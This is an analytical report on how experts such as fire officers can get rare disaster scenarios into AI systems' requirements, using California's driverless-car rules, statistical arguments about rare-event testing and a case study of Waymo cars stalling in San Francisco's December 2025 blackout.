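# Getting Rare Catastrophic Scenarios Into AI Developers' Requirements

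## How a disaster scenario becomes a requirement on an AI system

Developers build and test AI systems mostly on ordinary conditions, which supply most of the data and nearly all of the customers. But much of the possible harm lies in rare high-stakes conditions. For a driverless car, this may be a city-wide blackout; for a weather model, a storm stronger than any on record; for a chatbot, a conversation with someone about to attempt suicide. A failure in any of them can kill many people, cause very large financial losses, or immediately lead to one person's death.

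The people who understand disaster conditions seldom work for AI companies. A domain expert, such as a fire officer, a hurricane forecaster, an emergency physician or a power grid engineer, has working knowledge of the hazard or the service at risk, but not of AI development. To change what an AI system does, the expert has to get a scenario into the developer's requirements. A requirement is a stated condition that the system must meet, such as a behaviour, a test score, a response time or a legal duty.

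In some scenarios, the AI system fails during a disaster it didn't cause, as when a stalled driverless car blocks an ambulance or a hospital's prediction model misreads patients in a pandemic. In others, the system helps cause the disaster, for example by coaching someone through making a pathogen. This difference affects what experts can ask of developers. A fire officer can ask a developer to recreate a past blackout, but a biosecurity specialist has no such event to recreate and has to ask for a measurement of the system's dangerous abilities before anyone uses them.

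### From a fire officer's complaint to a legal duty

Suppose a fire officer tells a driverless-car company, "Your car must get out of our way when the signals are out." Any driver would understand this, but it is too vague for an engineer to do much with. It leaves open whether one dark signal is enough or a whole district must be dark, whether the car must drive off or may pull over, how soon it must act, and who checks that it does. California has worked through most of these questions in public, in a 2024 law, AB 1777, and in rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026.

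Before a disaster scenario can become a requirement, someone has to define the condition. The enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected event that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A blackout presumably qualifies, but the duties that follow concern how the company responds to officials, and none covers driving past dark traffic signals.

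The permit rules deal more directly with driving. A manufacturer must declare its operational design domain, the conditions (such as places, weather and road types) in which it intends its cars to work. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must also name the "commonly-occurring or restricted conditions" that its cars cannot handle reliably. The DMV's examples include snow, fog, black ice and construction zones, but not power failure. The list is open-ended, so the manufacturer has to think of power failure itself, and a scenario can be left out at this stage before anyone has argued about it. In October 2024, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), suggested that the DMV consider requiring emergency plans for natural disasters, power outages and communications outages. The city was still asking for this in February 2026, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments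 of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), two months after a blackout left driverless cars stopped in its streets.

AB 1777 translated the desired behaviour, "Get out of our way", into powers for a remote human operator at the company, who must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. Firefighters also wanted an indicator, readable from outside the car, that showed whether it would stay put. An earlier draft of the DMV's rules required one, but the adopted rules require an indicator only inside the cabin. In a letter that drew on the police and fire departments, SFMTA (2025) objected that the DMV had accepted industry arguments and deleted the external indicator. The letter described a crash near a freeway ramp where as many as five or six driverless cars had stopped close to an overturned vehicle. Crews could not tell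 whether the cars would move, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured.

AB 1777 also requires an operator to answer an official's call within 30 seconds, and the company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message. The company meets the second limit by issuing the instruction in time, even if some cars have not yet left. The law sets no deadline for sending staff to a car that cannot move. San Francisco's dispatchers and crews had waited as long as 90 minutes for such staff, according to SFMTA.

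A limit also needs a test, and the officer's demand was weakened most on this point. The April 2024 version of the bill would have required an outside body to check that each car model responds properly to emergency lights and sirens. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777* (2024) called it an unnecessary burden to single out one rule of the road when manufacturers already certify that their cars can follow all of them. The enacted law has no such check, and manufacturers also certify their own compliance with the 30-second limit. The city had asked for regular data on how quickly operators pick up, and complained in December 2025 that the revised draft did not mention this.

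Last, someone must be accountable for the result. California's rules, which are fairly firm on paper, make the manufacturer responsible. The DMV may renew a permit or approve a larger operational design domain only if the manufacturer certifies full compliance. The department can also restrict a fleet's size, area or speed, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). But nobody outside the company has to test what it certifies, so this check is only as reliable as the manufacturer's certificate.

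Where no regulator is involved, developers may never write much of this down. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, followed a text classifier for Brazil's national citizen-participation platform over 15 months and reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria that had guided the work. The team had formalised only 40% of them. It had no shared threshold for an acceptable result, and nobody evaluated the classifier's usefulness in practice. This was one low-stakes project, and the lead researcher worked on it, so the percentage is weak evidence about other projects. Still, a disaster scenario that only a few people have in mind could easily be dropped under a deadline.

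### Why a trained model is harder to pin down

In conventional software, programmers write behaviour as rules that they can read and correct, such as "If the signal is dark, treat the junction as a four-way stop." A trained model learns its behaviour from examples, through the automatic adjustment of a huge number of parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows. Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that when an image classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, no engineer can find the faulty line and fix it. Some errors will always remain, so only statistics over many test cases can show whether the model is good enough.

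Those statistics depend on the mix of cases. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, while one who reverses the numbers will report 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Wiesbrock advises sampling cases in proportion to how often they occur. This makes sense for a promise about average performance, but it offers poor protection against a scenario that occurs once in ten years, because that scenario would barely affect the average. An expert concerned about it needs a separate test with its own pass mark.

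*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) defines a safety requirement as a required performance plus the explicit conditions in which it must hold, such as pedestrian detection with a degraded camera. For language models, developers increasingly write requirements directly as test sets, scoring rubrics and thresholds, according to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026). A clinician's demand that a chatbot recognise a suicidal user then counts only as far as the test conversations and rubric capture it.

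Requirements engineers, whose field is the study of what systems must do, have a compact way to show where things go wrong. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, take it from earlier work by Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

Here R is the requirement, S is the specification (what the machine must do), and D is the set of assumptions about the world. If D holds and the machine behaves as S prescribes, R follows. For the fire officer, R is that the ambulance gets through. S might be that the car treats dark signals as four-way stops and asks a remote human assistant when it is unsure. D then includes the assumption that the assistant answers promptly. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, a surge of requests delayed those answers, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of what Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, told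 a city hearing. When such an assumption fails, a car can follow its specification and still block the ambulance.

With a trained model, even S is partly unknown, because it depends on what the training data contain and what they leave out. Bennaceur and colleagues demonstrated this in a driving simulator with an automated-braking system that combined ordinary braking code with an image detector trained on a general collection of photographs. In fair weather, the detector recognised adults fairly steadily but consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. Nobody had specified this behaviour. Children look small in the camera frame, and the training had not prepared the detector for them.

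The researchers' attempted repairs suggest that reporting a few failures may not be enough to fix a model. Retraining on 50 annotated failure cases changed almost nothing, while retraining on 1,000 annotated images of child pedestrians cut collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to zero. A larger detector scored better in general but still braked too late at short distances. The researchers attribute this to slower processing, but that explanation is open to doubt because the difference was only 1.6 milliseconds, or about two centimetres of travel at city speed. They also tried leaving the detector unchanged and adding a rule that made the car brake gently at 30% confidence that a pedestrian was there, and fully above 85%. With that rule, the car hit the child in 2 of 25 runs.

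These simulations are small, with only five runs per type of pedestrian in fog, so the exact rates mean little. The gap between 50 examples and 1,000 is more informative. A domain expert can often describe a handful of past disasters, which is enough to identify a weakness but may be far too few to correct it through training. The developer then has to simulate more cases or build conventional safeguards around the model.

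The operational design domain can also keep a disaster scenario out of the requirements. In the method of Bennaceur and colleagues, a failure counts against the system only if the scenario lies within the declared domain, which excludes extreme fog, for instance. Engineers commonly verify safety requirements only for the specified operating environment, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes. Some limit is reasonable because no machine works everywhere, but the developer usually sets it, and the system may still face a blackout that the declared domain excludes. Nor can anyone simply demand a complete list of conditions, since developers often choose machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the domain, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026).

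### Routes of influence

In joint development, experts and developers work on the same system, and the experts can object while it is still easy to change. A company may instead pay a panel of experts for advice, in which case the company picks the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

Red teaming means probing a system for harmful behaviour or failures. Domain specialists can judge what a flaw would do in the real world, but Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta warn in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that the work becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the findings, fixes the flaws and verifies the fixes.

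Standards are technical documents that committees of specialists agree on. They are often voluntary, but they can become part of the law. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that, after comments from the industry, the department rewrote its definition of a remote assistant to match a standard from SAE International, an engineering society. Law binds even unwilling developers, but it is slow, and developers lobby too. An incident can prompt changes much faster. Within days of the December blackout, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced a fleet-wide update that would give cars more information about regional outages.

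### Being consulted and having influence

Any of these routes can end in consultation alone, where experts speak at a hearing or test a model for a week and the product stays the same. The experts have had influence only if someone can trace a change in product behaviour, a test, a threshold or a legal duty back to what they said.

The 30-second limit passes. The bill's author was working on it with San Francisco's public safety officials, and the limit was in the April 2024 text and stayed in the final law. Manufacturers also took part in those talks, so the number may be a compromise. The exterior indicator fails because it was dropped after the experts had asked for it and seen it in a draft. Waymo's fleet update is harder to classify. It was clearly a response to the blackout, but the company's engineers could have worked out the change from their own data, without input from fire officers.

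California makes this kind of tracing unusually easy because the DMV has to publish its reasons for each amendment, and it often names the comments behind it. The same record shows where other parties had influence. For example, the department dropped a proposal that makers of heavy driverless trucks submit all their specific routes, after commenters called it burdensome. AI companies rarely publish anything comparable, so a missing trace is weak evidence that nobody listened. A traceable change may also fail in practice. Call records would show whether operators pick up within 30 seconds when half a city has lost power.

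San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, told California's utilities regulator that in recent years developers have collaborated most readily with local agencies while a permit decision was pending.

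## Why rare conditions get little weight in AI development

A developer has a reason to listen to a fire officer while a permit is pending. At other times, developers must divide their attention between rare conditions and everything customers encounter daily. Rare conditions get little weight partly for statistical reasons, which would affect even a company determined to be careful, and partly because of who takes part in development and who bears the losses when a system fails.

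### What an average score leaves out

Developers commonly judge a system by its average performance over many test cases. Suppose one use in 10,000 happens in a blackout, and the system fails every time. Making it perfect in blackouts would raise its overall score by just 0.01 percentage points. If a system is right 99% of the time, its score on a test of 10,000 randomly chosen cases typically varies by about 0.1 points through chance, so nobody would notice the improvement. The test also has a 37% chance of containing no blackouts.

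The picture changes once failures have costs. Suppose that ordinary failures occur in 1% of uses and cost one unit of harm each, while a failure in a blackout costs 100,000 units. In 10,000 uses, there will be about 100 ordinary failures, costing 100 units in total, and one blackout failure, costing 100,000. The blackout therefore carries 1,000 times the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability). Even if it cost only 100 units, it would matter as much as all the ordinary failures together. In symbols:

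average failure rate = Σ pᵢfᵢ

expected harm = Σ pᵢfᵢcᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of uses that fall in condition i, fᵢ is the failure rate in that condition, and cᵢ is the harm from one failure. A developer who tracks only the first sum leaves out how much harm each failure does.

These numbers are invented, but the way of thinking is common. Wiesbrock writes that one misclassification in 10,000 may well be satisfactory. That is reasonable for telling pandas from gibbons, where every mistake is about equally serious. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, more than half of them in automotive and other safety-critical AI. One, from industrial automation, complained that "edge cases are drowned in the signal of the average".

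Training also gives rare conditions little weight because developers usually train models to reduce average error, and thousands of ordinary examples outweigh a single disaster in that average. Training on squared error also tends to make weather models understate extremes.

### How many clean runs it takes

A developer might accept all this and give blackouts their own test. The next problem is the number of encounters it needs. If the true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

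(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a company needs 3,000 blackout encounters without a failure. If one trip in 100,000 meets a blackout, the fleet has to make 300 million trips to collect them. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 encounters, or 470 million trips. Strictly, the count applies to only one version of the software, so a company that updates its cars every few weeks has to argue that the earlier evidence still applies.

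Small tests prove very little by this standard. Bennaceur and colleagues gave each type of pedestrian five runs in fog. Even if the car had braked perfectly in all five, its failure rate could still have been as high as 45%.

The records may also omit the worst crashes. A product owner who analyses fleet data told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe crashes destroy the vehicle's recording hardware. The team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important 10%, which by this person's estimate account for 95% of fatal accidents. More driving would not fill the gap, because equally severe crashes would destroy those recorders too.

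### When one cause stops the whole fleet

The rule of three works only if the encounters are independent. In a correlated failure, one cause makes many units fail at once. Cars in one fleet run the same software and depend on the same mobile networks and the same pool of remote assistants, who can become overloaded, as they did in San Francisco. So if one car is stuck at a dark junction, others probably are too.

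Imagine that a company collects its 3,000 clean encounters from three blackouts, with 1,000 cars in each. If all the cars in a blackout always succeeded or failed together, the company would really have observed three trials. The upper bound would then be a 63% chance of failure in the next blackout, instead of 0.1%. For weaker links between the cars, survey statisticians have a convenient approximation:

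effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cars in each blackout, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 encounters carry about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the upper bound is near 10%.

Correlation also changes the harm in a way that per-car statistics do not show. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalls on one day in 1,000. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls per day, and ten or more stall on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If the cars all depend on one service that goes down on one day in 1,000, the city may see no stalled cars for almost three years and then 1,000 at once. Each car has the same record in both cases, so a limit on stalls per million miles cannot protect the city against the second. The city would need a limit on how many cars may be stopped at the same time, or a test of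 the whole fleet.

Language models have this problem too, because many people use copies of the same model. If the model gives bad advice about a chemical spill, it may give that advice to everyone who asks during the emergency.

### What experts know and developers seldom hear

Developers cannot test a condition until somebody has thought of it. Fire officers and emergency physicians have never written down much of what they know, even though they act on it. Usage logs are a poor substitute for that knowledge because they record what users did, mostly on ordinary days, and the people harmed by a failure are often not users. User research has a similar limit, because a designer who spends a day in a dispatch centre will almost certainly see a normal shift.

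Studies of AI teams somewhat support this explanation. *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) drew on 68 interviews with developers building AI for low-resource settings. These developers treated domain experts, such as farmers and radiologists, as data collectors who performed standardised, repeatable tasks, and they blamed poor data on the experts' work habits. Experts in that role have little chance to point out that the data omit rare conditions, such as the worst season in living memory.

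Expert knowledge can be diluted even when developers and experts have a good relationship. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team wanted to record real consultations but decided against it because recording might have damaged the trust the consultations depended on. Instead, it staged a few conversations with only four participants, then paid 18 teaching experts to chat with a simulated lecturer. This produced just over 130 dialogues, too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic ones modelled on them. It ran short of time and did not evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly. When the experts found it tedious to rate the chatbot's answers, the developers took over the rating.

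Each of these decisions was sensible, but together they made the project less likely to cover the unusual consultation that only an experienced adviser would remember. Synthetic data are unlikely to fill this gap. A practitioner interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues said that data generated from a few real samples cluster around those samples. The dataset looks larger, but the boundaries between classes remain poorly covered.

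Rare conditions can also get little weight when teams discover requirements by looking at what the model does. In the Brazilian text-classifier project that Ferreira and colleagues studied, most requirements emerged after modelling had started, from experiments, the model's outputs and integration work. This is an efficient way to find everyday problems, but a condition missing from the data produces no output for the team to react to.

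Developers may also understand safety more narrowly than emergency managers do. In interviews for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), developers asked open-ended questions about "AI safety" consistently talked about concrete, local engineering failures, such as invented facts, privacy leaks and unreliable behaviour. That understanding of safety does not easily cover a thousand cars stopping at once in a blackout.

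This evidence is thin. None of these studies was designed to follow a disaster scenario through development. The two closest accounts, of the teaching chatbot and the text classifier, each cover a single project with no physical hazard. They make it plausible that experts' warnings get lost, but don't show how often.

### Who pays for a rare failure

A patient in an ambulance stuck behind a stalled driverless car is not the car company's customer, so they cannot punish the company by choosing a different taxi. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces give companies some reason to prevent small accidents and accidents that harm customers, but too little to prevent catastrophes that harm others. Among developers of the most advanced AI, Trout also sees a race for market share, safety research that also benefits competitors, and overconfident founders.

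The law can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay it, but it was less clear that smaller startups could. Existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer that excludes infrastructure failure has little financial reason to ask how a system behaves in a blackout. Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, so the proposal deserves some caution, but what existing policies exclude is a separate, factual question.

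Legislators could also weaken liability. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to shield developers of the most advanced models from liability when their systems killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused over $1 billion in property damage. The protection would therefore apply only when the harm was very large. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that a developer would lose this protection only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. The developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the bill contained no way to enforce it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on liability bills in other states, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

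The AI safety law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 was a different bill, SB 315. It sets reporting standards for large-scale harms (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It also requires outside safety audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

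Release dates, like weak liability, can lead companies to give rare conditions little weight. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. It adds that internal red teams, made up mostly of adult technical professionals, test for the failures that such people can imagine. Public benchmarks, the shared tests companies use to compare their models, reward performance in common conditions for the arithmetic reasons given above. A company can advertise a two-point benchmark gain immediately, but it gains nothing from a model that behaves well in a blackout until a blackout happens.

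This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can outweigh competitive pressure, and that its effects have to be established in each setting. For example, if a self-driving taxi company's cars block a city and the news covers it, the company may lose passengers and perhaps its permit. The best evidence would be a record of a team dropping a rare-condition test to meet a release date, but companies seldom publish such decisions.

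### The Delphi study of 272 specialists

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and asked them how bad AI failures might be and who should prevent them. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

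The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, and members rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Members gave one set of estimates assuming that companies and governments would add no new precautions, and another assuming that they would add pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Without new precautions, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, it stayed above 10% for five.

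The panel also rated responsibility and vulnerability on five-point scales. For nearly all the risks, its median responsibility rating for general-purpose AI developers was 4 or 5, and its ratings for governments, regulators and standards bodies were about as high. Users and affected members of the public mostly received 4 or 5 for vulnerability but only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Saeri and colleagues conclude that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the burden, while most of the benefit goes to society. This agrees with the incentive explanation, but it is a judgement by specialists, not an observation of developers at work. It is also not entirely independent of Trout, who is one of the study's many authors.

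The probabilities are much less reliable than the ratings of responsibility. Some panel members had nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people invited through trackable channels completed the survey. Specialists in a danger often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than proven forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they defined catastrophe far more strictly, as about 800 million deaths. The panel disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale, and because the published figures are means, a minority with very high estimates can raise them.

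The study has further limits as a guide to getting disaster scenarios into requirements. It did not ask which precautions would work or what they would cost. People qualified as experts through their work on AI and its risks, so a fire officer or hurricane forecaster would not have qualified through knowledge of fires or hurricanes alone. The categories are also very broad ("false information", for example), so they give a developer a sense of responsibility but no scenario to test.

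### The case against chasing every disaster

A developer can reasonably object that the list of conceivable disasters is endless. Twenty conditions that are each present or absent, such as fog, dark signals, a dead phone network or a street parade, combine into more than a million situations. Requiring 3,000 clean runs for each would take over three billion runs, so the developer has to leave most of the situations out.

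The expected-harm calculation offers a way to choose, and it is close to standard practice. Saeri and colleagues note that the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. But the ranking depends on accurate likelihoods. The imaginary blackout outweighed ordinary failures by 1,000 to one because it occurred in one use in 10,000. If it occurred in one use in 10 million, the two would weigh the same, and at one in a billion, ordinary failures would outweigh the blackout by 100 to one. For an event that nobody has recorded, no data can show which of these figures is right, so anyone who can imagine a sufficiently terrible outcome could use a made-up probability to justify giving it priority.

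Overcaution can also harm people. A warning system can miss an event that happens or give a false alarm about one that doesn't. Suppose driverless cars pull over whenever their software detects a city-wide emergency. If one trip in 100,000 meets such an emergency and the software gives a false alarm on one trip in 1,000, the cars will make about 100 needless stops for every justified one. Any of these stops could block an ambulance. A test made up only of emergencies would not reveal the problem, because a car that always pulled over would pass. Weather forecasters call this flaw in testing the forecaster's dilemma.

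Waiting for evidence can also lead to deaths and injuries. Suppose driverless cars seriously injured one fewer person per million trips than human drivers do. If a company kept its cars off the road until it had proof of how they behave in blackouts, there would be 300 more serious injuries for every 300 million trips that people drove instead. A requirement covering rare conditions has to prevent enough harm to justify such a delay.

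These objections are strongest against scenarios that nobody has seen, and weaker against blackouts, storms and pandemics, whose frequency and effects people can estimate from past events. Very different disasters can also affect a machine in the same way. An earthquake, a storm and a power grid fault can all darken traffic signals and overload phone networks, so a developer who tests for those two effects does not need a complete list of causes.

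### Ways to test for rare events

Developers can't rely on ordinary use to reveal rare events. One alternative is a scenario library, a collection of described situations that every new version of a system has to pass. The review *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes how researchers combine expert knowledge with crash statistics to find such situations. Its examples include a car turning right at night while parked vehicles hide the cycle path, and unfamiliar vehicles such as e-scooters. Some scenarios come from circumstances outside the car and others from weaknesses in its sensors or software, so a library needs contributions from emergency crews as well as engineers. A library can only contain situations someone has thought of, and developers may tune a system so closely to the listed versions that it fails on slightly different ones.

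Simulation can supply the 3,000 blackouts that are too rare to collect on real roads, but only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes the failure. If the simulated remote assistants always answer immediately, the runs will not test the danger of overload, however many succeed. Practitioners differ on how far to trust artificial data. Of those Gopinath and colleagues interviewed, one used artificial scenarios for cases too rare to observe, while another doubted that computer-rendered scenes capture real conditions. A third trusted simulated depth measurements more than real ones taken outdoors because the latter were unreliable.

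Importance sampling makes simulation cheaper. The tester deliberately runs the rare condition far more often than it occurs, then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × fail(x)

Here p(x) is how often situation x occurs in reality, q(x) is how often the tester runs it, and fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If half of the simulated trips take place in a blackout, instead of one in 100,000, each blackout failure counts as 0.00002 of a failure. About 6,000 simulated trips then include as many blackouts as 300 million trips sampled at the real rate, and the overall average stays correct. Testers can therefore meet both Wiesbrock's demand for representative results and the fire officer's demand for enough blackouts, as long as they know how common blackouts are.

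The method is harder to use when testers do not know how to produce the extreme event. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) worked on this problem for heat waves in France and the US Midwest in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*. They started 400 runs of a physics-based climate model on 2 July and paused them at intervals. At each pause, a fast AI weather model forecast how hot each run would be at the start of August. The algorithm duplicated promising runs, ended others, and tracked the weights needed to recover the true probabilities.

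With these 400 runs, the researchers accurately estimated the strength of heat waves that occur once in 50,000 years. They could check this because their climate model needed little enough computing to run 50,000 times. An ordinary set of 400 runs gave accurate estimates only for heat waves that occur up to about once in 50 years. The results depended heavily on the score, the number that decides which runs to duplicate. When the researchers used the current temperature as the score, the estimates levelled off for heat waves rarer than about once in 100 years, falsely suggesting that heat waves could get no stronger. A tester of an AI product would need a similar score to show that a run is heading towards failure, and a poor one could make the product look much safer than it is. The heat-wave study also doesn't establish how closely the climate model's extremes match those of the real atmosphere.

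Testers can run a stress test without estimating how likely the condition is. They impose a severe condition on the whole system at once and see what breaks. For a driverless fleet, they could darken every signal in a simulated district, slow the phone network, and send all the resulting questions to the real team of remote assistants. Because every car faces the same condition at once, the test can expose correlated failures that testing each car separately would miss. It doesn't give a failure rate, though, and someone has to decide how severe to make it. A fleet that copes with a two-hour outage in one district may still stop in a longer or wider one, and assistants who know a drill is coming may answer faster than usual.

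## Driverless cars in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic signals went dark across the affected districts while hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the road.

### Hour by hour

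The best records come from Waymo and the city, the two sides of the argument that followed. Waymo (2026) answered questions from California's utilities regulator on 30 January, and SFMTA replied two weeks later on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) includes the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

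| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars go on carrying passengers. | Waymo |
| 2:18 pm | Firefighters set out for the substation. On arrival they find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power. | Waymo |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still serving the city. | Mass Transit |
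| About 5 pm | The cars' requests for human help climb far above normal. | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for a call near 7th Street. A stalled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. | SFMTA |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car blocks one of the fire crews. | SFMTA |
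| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Mawakana about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue. | Mass Transit |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher trying to get the Grant Avenue car moved is still on hold with Waymo. | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day. | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana texts the mayor that all the locations are clear. | Mass Transit |

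Waymo blames a backlog of requests that began around 5 pm. That cannot explain why the car at the substation was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, when, according to Waymo, its cars were having no notable trouble at dark traffic signals. The car may have been stuck in traffic, but the crew still had to spend time dealing with it.

After suspending the service, Waymo let trips in progress continue, so some cars stayed on the streets. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, explained at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. In a message at 8:24, Mawakana apologised for the "disconnect" and said that crews had cleared the cars before 7 and had promised to tell the mayor.

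### Counting the stalled cars

Waymo at first declined to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 "stoppage events" between noon and 11 pm. The regulator defines these as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, such as advice from a remote assistant. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but only 829 Waymo cars entered the blackout area that day, an average of about two stops per car.

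More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and the company knew of two more that first responders had moved. The city counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. Waymo says some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, for example when a car was waiting behind stationary traffic.

The 96% figure is a poor measure of harm because it counts a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop alike, as long as the car eventually drove off. San Francisco cannot tell the short stops from the long ones, because Waymo has kept their length and location confidential. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), even the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had been learning of immobilised cars from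 social media and the news, though its new rules now require companies to report them.

The city's own count is much smaller but more informative. SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved several cars, and emergency services were mentioned in a fifth. In seven, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case delaying it by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks its staff missed many other incidents because they were busy keeping services running.

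Dispatchers also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. 911 calls were about 40% above a normal day's, so the dispatchers had little time to spare. SFMTA's filing does not report any deaths or injuries from the delays.

### How a cautious rule stopped the cars

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and says they worked well in smaller outages. This time the cars sent so many requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

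In March 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to KQED. A simple calculation shows how quickly such a team can become overloaded:

assistants needed = requests per minute × minutes per request

The request figures in this example are invented. Suppose all 70 assistants are on duty and cars send 12 requests a minute, each taking five minutes. These requests occupy 60 assistants and leave ten free. Now suppose gridlock stretches each request to seven minutes, because the assistant has to wait for the junction to clear before the car can move. The same 12 requests a minute now need 84 assistants. The 70 on duty can finish only ten a minute, so the queue grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait 12 minutes before an assistant looks at it.

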